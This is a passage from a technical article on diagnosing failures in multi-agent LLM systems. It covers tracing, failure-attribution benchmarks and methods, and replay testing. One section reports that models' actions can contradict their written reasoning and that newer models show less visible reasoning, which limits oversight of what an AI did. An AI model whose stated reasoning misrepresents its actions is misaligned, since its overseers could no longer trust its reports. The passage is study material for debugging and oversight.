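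A simple model confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models $n$ agents working on separate parts, where each fails with probability $p$ and any one failure spoils the result. The team then fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$, so it can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. The teams in Kim's main experiment had no more than four agents. The amplification figures also didn't predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency.

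Many other comparisons give the team far more computing power than the single agent. In April 2026, Tran and Kiela gave both the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning). They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and two Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, debates 38.0% and pipelines 37.6%. With 500 tokens or more, a single agent was always the best or statistically tied with the best. Teams led only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

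In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, including those by Kim and by Tran. Many of the original comparisons were between a team and one answer from one model. A vote among several independent answers from the same model is a fairer comparison, since it also uses extra computation but needs no communication. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below votes or opponents with matched budgets. This average doesn't show how often teams help in general, because the nine studies are not a random sample and six of them were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams.

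According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can still help if they have different information, their models make different mistakes, or an outside verifier can tell good changes from bad ones.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

The success of one large team depended on such a verifier. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the motion can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*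 (2026). The result is a proof in Lean, a language that computers can check.

The simple chain model makes such a success look almost impossible. If the proof had needed 10,000 unchecked steps, each correct with probability 0.9999, all of them would have been right only 37% of the time. A search for a proof is different because most attempts can fail. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a chance of one in a thousand. The probability that at least one succeeds is

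$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt among thousands of failures, which a proof checker does reliably. It also stops errors from spreading, because no agent has to trust another's proof of an intermediate result. In the repair formula, a perfect checker reduces $a$, the probability that correct work becomes wrong, to zero. The limit $b/(a+b)$ is then 1, as long as agents sometimes repair mistakes.

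The Navier–Stokes result shows how much time running agents in parallel can save, which comparisons at equal compute leave out. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work. The result doesn't show that the agents gained from communicating, because there is no comparison with 10,000 agents working separately on the same budget.

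Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. Veldra's checker had the same limitation. It correctly confirmed a conversion, but nobody had told it to check whether the amount came from the right year. Although no program can verify a whole company report as Lean verifies a proof, a program can compare the year in the source with the year in the question, which would have stopped the error before it reached the analyst.

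## Why the record of a run hides the cause

The Veldra example is easy to follow because every message is visible. Someone investigating a real run has only the trace, which often leaves out the messages. Even a complete trace may not reveal the cause, because it doesn't show what would have happened if one step had been different.

### How a trace links its records

A trace consists of nested records called spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or the whole job of one agent. It has a start time, an end time, a status, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans of a run share one trace identifier.

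OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, is developing common names for these records. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for an agent's job is `invoke_agent`. A model call is usually `chat` and a tool call is `execute_tool`. With invented times, the first part of the Veldra run would look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds |
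|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` planner | 0–40 |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` (planner writes to the searcher) | 0–3 |
| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent` searcher | 3–16 |
| 4 | 3 | `chat` (searcher writes a query) | 3–5 |
| 5 | 3 | `execute_tool` web search | 5–7 |
| 6 | 3 | `chat` (searcher chooses a report) | 7–9 |
| 7 | 3 | `execute_tool` open document | 9–11 |
| 8 | 3 | `chat` (searcher writes its reply) | 11–16 |
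| 9 | 1 | `chat` (planner writes to the analyst) | 16–19 |

The parent identifiers show which operation started which, but not where information went. The $480 million figure passed from span 8 to span 9 through the planner's context, and no identifier connects those spans. To follow the figure, an investigator has to search for it in the inputs and outputs of each span.

The chain can also break where an agent calls a tool on another server. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent and the tool server produce two separate traces unless the agent's software sends its trace identifier with the request and the server uses it. The server's spans then appear under the agent's tool call.

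The conventions are unfinished. Work on them began in April 2024 with model calls and later extended to agents, tools and retrieval. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had published no official release by August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). On December 4, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that they all still had "Development" status, which means field names can change. Software that adopted an early version keeps the old names by default, so a trace that combines several components may have two names for the same field.

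Support for agent tracing is growing. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry traces to its developer platform in October as a public beta, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). But each new agent framework needs its own tracing code, which takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026).

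### What is often missing

By default, these traces contain no prompts, model outputs, search queries, retrieved documents, tool arguments or tool results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes all of them optional. A default trace of the Veldra run would show that the searcher ran a search and opened a document, how long this took and how many tokens each model call used. It wouldn't show the query, the report or the figure of 480 million dollars.

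| Often missing | Why | What an investigator can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context of each model call | Off by default, and long texts may exceed storage limits | Whether a fact reached the agent |
| Retrieved passages | Off by default | What the agent read |
| Prompt and model versions | The developer didn't number the prompts, or the trace has only the general model name | Whether a change came before the failure |
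| Retries | One span covers a call and its automatic retries | How many attempts failed, and why |
| Text dropped by summarising | The harness saves only the summary | Which detail the agent lost |
| Order of parallel events | Different machines have different clocks | Which version of a file an agent read |

Switching on the optional fields fills only some of these gaps. For each retrieved document, the convention specifies an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If the document has changed since the run, the investigator can't see what the agent read.

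A retry can also disappear from the record. The convention treats a model call and its automatic retries as one operation, so a call that hits a rate limit twice and then succeeds can appear as a single slow, successful call.

Without the prompts, an investigator who uses token counts to look for lost text can misread them. A sudden fall in input tokens could mean that the harness had summarised the history, but Holloran points out that providers count differently. OpenAI's input figure includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's main figure excludes it. If the tracing code copies Anthropic's figure without adding the cached part, the count can fall even though the context has grown.

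Timestamps can put events in the wrong order when agents work in parallel. Suppose one agent updates a shared file at 120 milliseconds past noon, and another agent, whose clock runs 50 milliseconds slow, logs a read of the file at 100 milliseconds past noon. The trace lists the read first, although it happened 30 milliseconds after the update. Recording the file's version number with each read and update avoids this problem.

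In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much missing inputs matter. They examined 184 failed runs from Who&When, an earlier collection that records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably determine which agent and step were responsible. For one of these runs, the researchers recovered the inputs by rerunning the original system, which largely resolved the ambiguity. Removing the inputs from their own collection of complete traces also made automatic diagnosis less accurate.

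### Why a complete record may not be enough

Suppose the trace of the Veldra run contains every word. The symptom appears at the end, long after the searcher chose the wrong report in span 6. An investigator who works backwards first reaches the checker and the analyst, whose steps look reasonable given their inputs. The investigator can see the mistake only by comparing the year in the user's question with the year in the report.

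Omissions are harder to find because a trace has no entry for a step that didn't happen. The checker didn't open the annual report, but the trace doesn't record that. An investigator needs a list of the steps that should have happened to notice the omission.

Faults can also combine. Veldra's trace shows both the wrong report and the missing year, but not whether the planner would have noticed the mismatch if the searcher had stated the year. If the planner had also asked for 2024 by mistake, and the searcher would have opened the 2024 report whatever the planner asked for, correcting either fault alone would have left the answer wrong. An investigator who tested the faults one at a time might then dismiss both.

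### The same task takes another path

Comparing a failed run with a successful one does not solve these problems, because two runs of the same system seldom match step by step. Ma and colleagues measured this variation across the 12 systems in MAESTRO, using one measure for which agents called which and another for the order of the calls.

Suppose the planner makes five calls in each of two runs:

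| Call | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Searcher |
| 2 | Searcher | Analyst |
| 3 | Analyst | Searcher |
| 4 | Analyst | Checker |
| 5 | Checker | Analyst |

The Jaccard similarity ignores order and repetition. It divides the number of caller–recipient pairs that occur in both runs by the number that occur in either. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of pairs, then

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|} = \frac{3}{3} = 1,$$

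because the planner called the same three agents in both runs. If run 2 had skipped the checker, the similarity would be 2/3.

The other measure uses the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both runs, even with other calls in between. Here one such series is searcher, searcher, analyst. Dividing its length by the length of the longer run gives

$$\frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

Across the MAESTRO systems, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.86 and the order similarity 0.65. A travel planner whose agents took turns in a fixed order scored 1.0 on both. At the other extreme, a system that revises its plan as it works averaged 0.47 in order similarity when Ma and colleagues compared its runs on different models.

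An unusual pair, such as an agent calling another that it never normally calls, is therefore a better warning sign than an unusual order. But neither measure depends on what the agents wrote. If Veldra's searcher had opened the correct report, the agents could have made the same calls in the same order. Both similarities would then be 1, even though one run's answer is 400 million euros and the other's is 450 million.

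### Why judges disagree about the same output

Ma and colleagues also gave three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) the same final outputs, correct answers and definitions of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right but disagreed on what kind of failure had occurred.

In one run, the system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B classed this reply as an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classed it as a wrong fact or entity. An investigator who relied on Gemini's label might search for a misleading source, even though the reply points to a missing tool.

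The judges were also poor at identifying exceptions and timeouts, because they had no signals from the run itself. A judge can therefore see the correct answer in the log of one of MAESTRO's endless review loops and pass the run. A program that monitors the run live can detect that it did not end properly, but a judge that reads the log later needs a field that records how the run ended.

### Written reasoning as evidence

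Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can give an investigator leads when the trace includes it. If Veldra's searcher had written that a report published in 2025 must cover 2025, the investigator would have found the mistake at once.

But the searcher could have opened the first result without writing anything about the year. The model's internal calculations determine what it does, and its written text may leave out the ones that led to an action. Sebin and colleagues found that a model's actions may even contradict its written reasoning.

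Newer models write out less of their reasoning. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both reported evidence that models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning.

If asked afterwards why it chose the report, the agent can only generate a plausible explanation from the text it receives, because the model has no memory of the choice. The recorded tool call and context are better evidence of what the agent did and what information it had.

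### What to record and what it costs

A useful trace needs at least the following:

- the trace identifier and parent of every span, including those on tool servers
- the complete input and output of every model call, with the exact model version and settings
- the version of every prompt and tool description
- the arguments and full result of every tool call, with a separate entry for each retry
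- the text of every retrieved passage, with its source and the date the system fetched it
- the text before and after each summary
- the version number of any shared data that an agent reads or changes
- the way the run ended, such as normal completion, timeout or cancellation

Developers can collect much of this without rewriting their agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the models to copy every request and response, along with the tool interactions that followed. They also saved the system's code and configuration, which replaying a run also requires.

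Storage costs rise quickly because each model call repeats most of the previous context. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls and its context grows by 2,000 tokens each time. Saving every context in full takes

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}550{,}000$$

tokens, or about 10 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving only the new text each time takes 100,000 tokens, about 25 times less. The harness can rebuild each full context from these pieces, provided it also records every point where it removed or summarised text.

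Tracing can also slow the system down. Ma and colleagues suggest reducing the overhead by keeping only a sample of traces or recording less detail. But if a system keeps a random 1% of its traces, an investigator has only a one in a hundred chance of finding the trace of a particular failed run. Keeping every trace that contains an error signal doesn't help with silent failures. It may be better to record every run in full and delete the records after a fixed period, as long as the period is long enough for users to report a wrong answer.

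Privacy is the hardest problem to reduce, because the text that explains a failure may also contain a customer's name, medical details or account number. Holloran warns that the company storing the traces probably has looser access controls than the developer's own database. For systems in use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The investigator then needs permission to read the text, which must still be stored when someone complains.

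## Finding the responsible agent and step

With a complete trace, an investigator can look for the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, a task researchers call failure attribution. Doing this by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 logs, or nearly half an hour per log. Most research therefore tries to automate the task with a judge model or another program. To score such a program, researchers need to define the responsible step, and the two main definitions can identify different steps in the same run.

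### Two definitions of the decisive error

In another version of the Veldra run, the checker is instead instructed to compare the year in the source with the year in the question.

| Step | Agent | Action | Uses results of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for Veldra's 2025 revenue and some background | None |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the 2024 report and replies "480 million dollars", with a link | Step 1 |
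| 3 | Second searcher | Finds the address of Veldra's head office | Step 1 |
| 4 | Analyst | Converts the amount to 400 million euros | Step 2 |
| 5 | Checker | Approves the figure without opening the report | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Planner | Tells the user that revenue in 2025 was 400 million euros | Steps 1, 4 and 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, they choose the earliest:

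$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}.$$

Here $\tau^{(t)}$ is the failed run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Correcting step 2 would give the analyst the right amount, so the answer would be right. Correcting step 5 would probably also make the run succeed, because the checker would send the figure back. Step 2 comes first, so the searcher is responsible.

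Chen and colleagues use another definition in TraceElephant, their benchmark of complete traces from April 2026. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

The run can still succeed after step 2, because the checker's job is to catch a wrong year. The checker fails to do this at step 5, so it is responsible. Taken literally, the formula would identify an even later step, since the planner could still open the link before answering. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which agent had the explicit job of correcting the mistake.

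Both answers are useful to a developer, because the first shows where the wrong figure came from and the second shows which safeguard failed. But a judge model that names the checker would score a point under only one of the two definitions.

### Runs with two faults

Suppose the analyst also used a wrong exchange rate, 1.50 dollars to the euro instead of 1.20. The system then reports 320 million euros, when the right answer is 450 million. Correcting only the year gives 360 million, and correcting only the rate gives 400 million. The run has no single decisive error, because neither correction alone fixes the answer.

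This conclusion depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions change to ensure correctness. If this means that later agents make no further mistakes, correcting step 2 also fixes the exchange rate, and the searcher is responsible again. But on that reading, even a harmless early slip would be decisive, because correcting it would also correct everything after it.

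*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when no single correction saves the run, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the example, correcting the rate brings the answer to within 50 million euros of the truth, while correcting the year leaves it 90 million away, so under this rule the analyst would be responsible. If an answer can only be right or wrong, however, neither correction reduces the failure, and the rule doesn't identify a decisive error.

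*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) introduces RootSE, a benchmark of failed runs by single coding agents. RootSE includes only runs in which exactly one test failed, because several failing tests may reflect separate mistakes. This filter reduced the collection from 364 runs to 102. The remaining runs are easier to label clearly, but they may not represent the failures a developer sees.

### Who&When, the starting point

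Zhang and colleagues collected the 184 logs in Who&When from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer questions requiring research and tool use. The logs don't include the agents' inputs. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the logs, each with at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have about 52 steps on average and up to 130.

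With GPT-4o as the judge, the study's best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for naming the step, at 14.2%. The first method averaged less than 9% for steps, and the second averaged 32% for agents. Each figure is an average over short and long logs, and over tests with and without the correct answer. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds the right step 11.6% of the time, so the best method for steps was only slightly better than chance.

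### Asking a judge to read the log

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a log to the judge. The simplest is to show it the user's question and the whole log, and ask which agent and step were responsible for the failure. The judge can compare early steps with late ones, but it may overlook a detail in a long log.

Alternatively, the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one in which it finds a mistake. In the six-step trace, it would ideally stop at step 2. But a failed run usually contains mistakes that did no lasting harm. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every mistake in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the mistakes that were not decisive. A judge that stops at the first mistake doesn't read the later steps, so it can't check whether an agent repaired it.

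In the third method, the judge chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half again, until one step remains. The judge can't return to a half it has rejected, so every choice must be right. A log of 128 steps requires seven choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, all seven are right only 21% of the time. To find the mistake in the six-step trace, the judge would first have to reject steps 4 to 6, even though they contain the wrong answer and the failed check.

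On the long logs, Zhang and colleagues combined methods by having a judge read the whole log to name the agent, then examine only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 7.9% for reading every step. In TraceElephant, however, judges found the step more often by reading the whole log than by reading it in stages (28.1% against 16.7%, with the correct answer supplied). Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer traces overload the judge in the later stages.

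TrajDebug, the system that Qi and colleagues built, follows each mistake through the rest of the run:

1. A model lists the mistakes. For each one, it has to quote both the wrong statement and the instruction or evidence that contradicts it.
2. It groups mistakes about the same thing, then checks whether a later step corrected them and whether they affected the outcome.
3. It chooses the decisive error, normally from the mistakes that affected the outcome.

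In the Veldra trace, TrajDebug would have to quote "2025" from the planner's request and "2024" from the report. It would then find that no agent corrected the mismatch and that the final answer contains the resulting figure.

### Searching backwards through a graph

A graph can show which steps depended on which others. AgentTrace (Wang, 2026) builds one from the log without using a language model. It draws an arrow from each action to the same agent's next one, from each message to its recipient, and from each piece of data to the step that uses it. It then starts at the symptom and follows the arrows backwards.

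In the six-step trace, the symptom appears at step 6:

1. Step 6 used steps 1, 4 and 5, so these are the first suspects.
2. Steps 4 and 5 both used step 2, which joins the list.
3. Step 2 used step 1, which is already there, so the search ends.

The search never reaches step 3 because no later step used the address. This rules out only one of the six steps, but in a long trace with many side tasks the search can rule out far more. It can also miss the responsible step if the trace lacks a link between steps, which is common in real records.

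After the search finds the steps that could contain the mistake, AgentTrace ranks them with a score. A step's position gets 70% of the weight, its connections get 20%, and signs such as error words and expressions of doubt get the remaining 10%. None of these features compares the year in the report with the year in the question.

AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But the runs were all synthetic: a program generated a correct run of 8 to 15 steps, inserted one fault and carried its effects forward. It put 60% of the faults in steps 2 and 3. When AgentTrace used only position, it was still right 87.3% of the time. Always choosing one of those two steps would be right at most 60% of the time, so the distance between fault and symptom probably follows a pattern in these runs.

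Real runs may not have this pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the decisive steps clustered early in Magentic-One's runs but were spread throughout CaptainAgent's. In the runs that Qi and colleagues collected, the decisive steps tended to come in the middle or later.

Other systems use a language model to build and interpret the graph. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents EMFA, which also searches backwards from the symptom but then goes through the suspects in their original order and assesses what each did to the information. In the Veldra trace, step 2 introduces the wrong year, step 4 passes on its effect and step 6 exposes it. EMFA searches separately for loops, since agents can repeat a futile action without passing on any wrong information. It keeps up to four suspects, and a model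 predicts which repair would have prevented the failure. EMFA does not rerun the system to test this prediction.

DCFA also starts with a graph, then examines the steps around its first suspect. A model writes corrected versions of the steps and predicts the answer that would follow. The system measures how close this answer is in meaning to the correct one, so it needs a reference answer. In one Magentic-One run, the web agent returned an incomplete description of a programming language, the orchestrator passed it on, and the assistant then invented a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant because correcting its step had the largest predicted effect.

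### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

If a system sometimes succeeds at a task, its successful runs can help locate the fault. FAMAS, a 2025 method described in *TrajAudit*, reruns the failed task many times. A language model converts each action to a standard form, so two differently worded searches for the same thing count as one action. FAMAS then ranks actions by how strongly they are associated with failure.

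Suppose the Veldra system runs ten times and fails six times. It opens the 2024 report in all six failed runs and in none of the successful ones, which makes that action suspicious. Converting dollars to euros is not suspicious, because the system does it in all ten runs. But the system also reports 400 million euros in exactly the six failed runs, so the comparison can't separate the cause from its effects without considering their order. The method also fails if the system opens the wrong report in every run, because there are no runs without the error to compare against.

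Someone also has to know which runs succeeded, and that normally requires the correct answer or a reliable test. Repeated runs can be expensive too. *TrajAudit* puts the average cost of one run on a coding task at nearly a dollar.

### Training a model to diagnose

A developer can also train a smaller model to find the responsible agent and step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such model, AgenTracer, as Qwen3-8B trained further with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. An automated process produced the labels, so the model may also have learned that process's mistakes. Liao and colleagues' comparison lists AgenTracer's published step accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for short logs and 20.7% for long ones. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer, FAMAS and two other methods but could not match the published results.

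Small models may contain more information about the responsible step than their answers show. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs tested. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and it found the right step in 47.6%. They conclude that the model often encodes the right step without naming it. But they trained the probe on other logs from the same benchmark, Who&When, so it may partly have learned where mistakes usually occur in that benchmark.

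In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a program to predict which events would change a run most if removed. On unfamiliar kinds of trace, its five choices included 93% of the most influential events on average, compared with about 45% for random choice. But an influential event isn't necessarily a mistake. Removing the planner's request at step 1 would change the whole Veldra run, although the planner did nothing wrong.

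The methods need different information and vary widely in cost:

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log | No, but it helps | 17,000 tokens for a long log |
| Judge halves the log | No, but it helps | Twice as many tokens |
| Judge reads step by step | No, but it helps | Five times as many tokens |
| AgentTrace | No, but someone has to mark the symptom | 0.12 seconds, no model calls |
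| DCFA | Yes | Five times the tokens and 20 times the time of reading the whole log |
| FAMAS | Yes, or a reliable test | Many complete reruns |
| AgenTracer | No | About 2,500 labelled failures for training |

DCFA's second stage raises average step accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% but increases the time per log from 32 seconds to 300. A developer with many failures to examine might reasonably skip it.

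### How accurate the methods are now

Who&When remains the most widely used test, which makes it possible to follow progress on the same logs. All figures are percentages.

| Method and judge model | Correct answer supplied? | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | No | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
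| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | No | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| TrajDebug, Qwen3-235B (August 2026) | No | Not reported | 48.4 | Not reported | 22.4 |
| DCFA, average of six models (September 2026) | Yes | Not reported | 44.8 | Not reported | 20.7 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o (October 2026) | No | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 (October 2026) | No | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The last row comes from Zheng and colleagues, who also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus 4.8 was best at identifying the responsible step in the long logs, at 39.3%, and Terra was best in the short ones, at 52.4%. A current model with a simple prompt does about as well as an elaborate procedure built on GPT-4o, but this doesn't show how well the procedures would work with the newest models. EMFA was less accurate with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, so a newer model doesn't always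 improve it.

Small differences in the table mean little. EMFA's lead over the previous best method on the long logs was 3.45 points, or two logs out of 58. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues correspond to 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes the score by 3.6 points. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models could have seen its labels in training.

TraceElephant shows how much a fuller trace helps a judge find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Chen and colleagues tested judges on 220 failed runs, 176 from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One and 44 from a single coding agent. The best method that didn't rerun the system was an agent running on GPT-4o, which could open the full input and output of any step. Given the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Accuracy fell to 54% for agents and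 17% for steps when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. With the full trace but without the answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Judges found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of a run and 52% of the time when it was in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, while a late one often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

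Agent-level accuracy can make a method look better than it is. In TraceElephant, agents that browse the web or edit code are responsible for about half of the failures, so a method that always blamed them could score close to 50% without reading a trace.

Qi and colleagues also tested TrajDebug on their own benchmark of 486 failed runs, all by single agents, so there is no score for identifying the responsible agent. Running on Qwen3-235B and without being given the correct answer, TrajDebug found the right step in 52.8% of 400 tool-use runs and 24.4% of 86 long coding runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt reached 52.5% and 17.4%. TrajDebug on the weaker model therefore did about as well as Gemini on the tool-use runs and found the right step in six more of the coding runs.

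These percentages don't show whether TrajDebug is better or worse than the method tested on TraceElephant, because the benchmarks differ in run length, the information in their traces and their definition of the responsible step.

### When experts disagree about the step

In all of these scores, the right answer is a human label, but experts often disagree about what that label should be. The three experts who labelled Who&When were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and settled those cases by discussion. Other studies measured agreement before any discussion, using measures on which 1 means perfect agreement, as with kappa.

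| Runs | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|
| Tool use by single agents (Qi and colleagues) | 0.91 |
| RootSE, coding by single agents | 0.78 |
| Long coding runs by single agents (Qi and colleagues) | 0.67 |
| TraceElephant, mostly multi-agent | 0.64 |

The studies used different versions of the measure, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. Agreement was highest for the tool-use tasks, perhaps because they have explicit rules that an agent either follows or breaks. On the multi-agent runs in TraceElephant and the long coding runs, experts who read the same trace often chose different steps. A judge as good as one of these experts would still lose points whenever its choice differed from the label.

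*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single right label. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and sees an attempt to write code as a mistake, while another accepts it as a reasonable plan.

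Part of this disagreement arises because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. A strict expert would mark more steps than a lenient one even if both agreed on the worst mistake, so the 16.2% is not comparable with the agreement figures in the table.

MP-Bench scores how well a judge ranks the steps in a log, from 0 to 1, instead of measuring accuracy. The score is highest when the judge's list starts with the steps that most experts marked. The judge works from the log alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on CaptainAgent's short logs, where random rankings scored 0.31, and 0.44 on Magentic-One's longer logs, where random rankings scored 0.13. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. The results support this for the short logs, but 0.44 leaves much room for improvement on the long ones.

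The labels can be useful even when they aren't unique, because a developer needs only one correction that works. The RootSE researchers corrected the labelled step in 30 of their runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded, though another correction might have worked as well.

A short list of candidates may therefore be more useful than a single answer. Asking three different models once each gave In and colleagues better lists than asking one model three times. The best combinations scored 0.50 on the longer logs and 0.82 on the short ones. If the models disagree, the investigator can read the steps they named and check the reason given for each against the trace before rerunning anything.

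## Testing a suspected cause by replay, and repairing it

An investigator who suspects a step after reading a trace can correct that step and run the system again. A right answer on the rerun doesn't show that the correction helped, because the new run might have taken a different path even without it.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

Luan and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much chance affects reruns. They ran 200 web tasks once on each of three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. These failures and their human annotations make up the SymFail dataset.

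The researchers then reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. At least one rerun failed for 39 of the 54, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed in total. A developer who had made a harmless change just before such a rerun could easily have blamed the change for the failure.

A failed task can also succeed by chance when it is rerun. When Luan and colleagues restarted the failed tasks from scratch, up to three times each, 6.90% of them succeeded. In one of the failed tasks, CrewAI agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The weather records were on dynamic web pages, and the text the agents extracted from them didn't contain the observations.

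Luan and colleagues also tried two repairs that gave the system its earlier answer and asked it to look for mistakes. Both times it replied that it could not determine the rate, which the benchmark marked as a failure. A developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have preferred the guess to the two honest replies.

### How replay works

Replay removes some of this chance by holding the early part of a run fixed. SymTrace, the replay program that Luan and colleagues built, works as follows:

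1. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, every reply, and the order in which they occurred. It also saves the task, the starting state and the configuration.
2. It restarts the same system from the same starting state.
3. Whenever an agent calls a model or tool, it compares the call with the recorded one at that position. If the two match, it returns the recorded reply. If they differ, it stops, because the run has left its original path.
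4. At the suspected step, it applies the investigator's change.
5. From there on, it sends every call to the real models and tools and lets the run finish.

To test Veldra's searcher, an investigator would feed back the planner's request and the original search results, then replace the searcher's choice of report with the one for 2025. If the answer becomes 450 million euros in nearly every replay, the choice of report probably caused the failure. The investigator also needs to run the same number of replays with the original choice as a control. If the control runs succeed just as often, the correction made no difference.

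### What replay cannot hold fixed

Every step after the changed one runs live, so replays of the same change can end differently. In one SymFail task, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. Websites can also respond differently, as the rate-limit error in the replay of the Stephen King task showed. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can give different replies to the same request. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this to providers processing requests in batches of varying size, which changes how the numbers inside the model are rounded.

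Replaying a recorded reply restores what the agent saw, but doesn't repeat the changes an outside service made. Suppose the original run created a customer record. On replay, the agent receives the stored confirmation, but if someone has since reset the database, a later live step will look for a record that doesn't exist. The investigator has to restore a saved copy of the database or safely create the record again. Live steps can also do damage, such as sending a second refund, so they should run against a test copy of the service.

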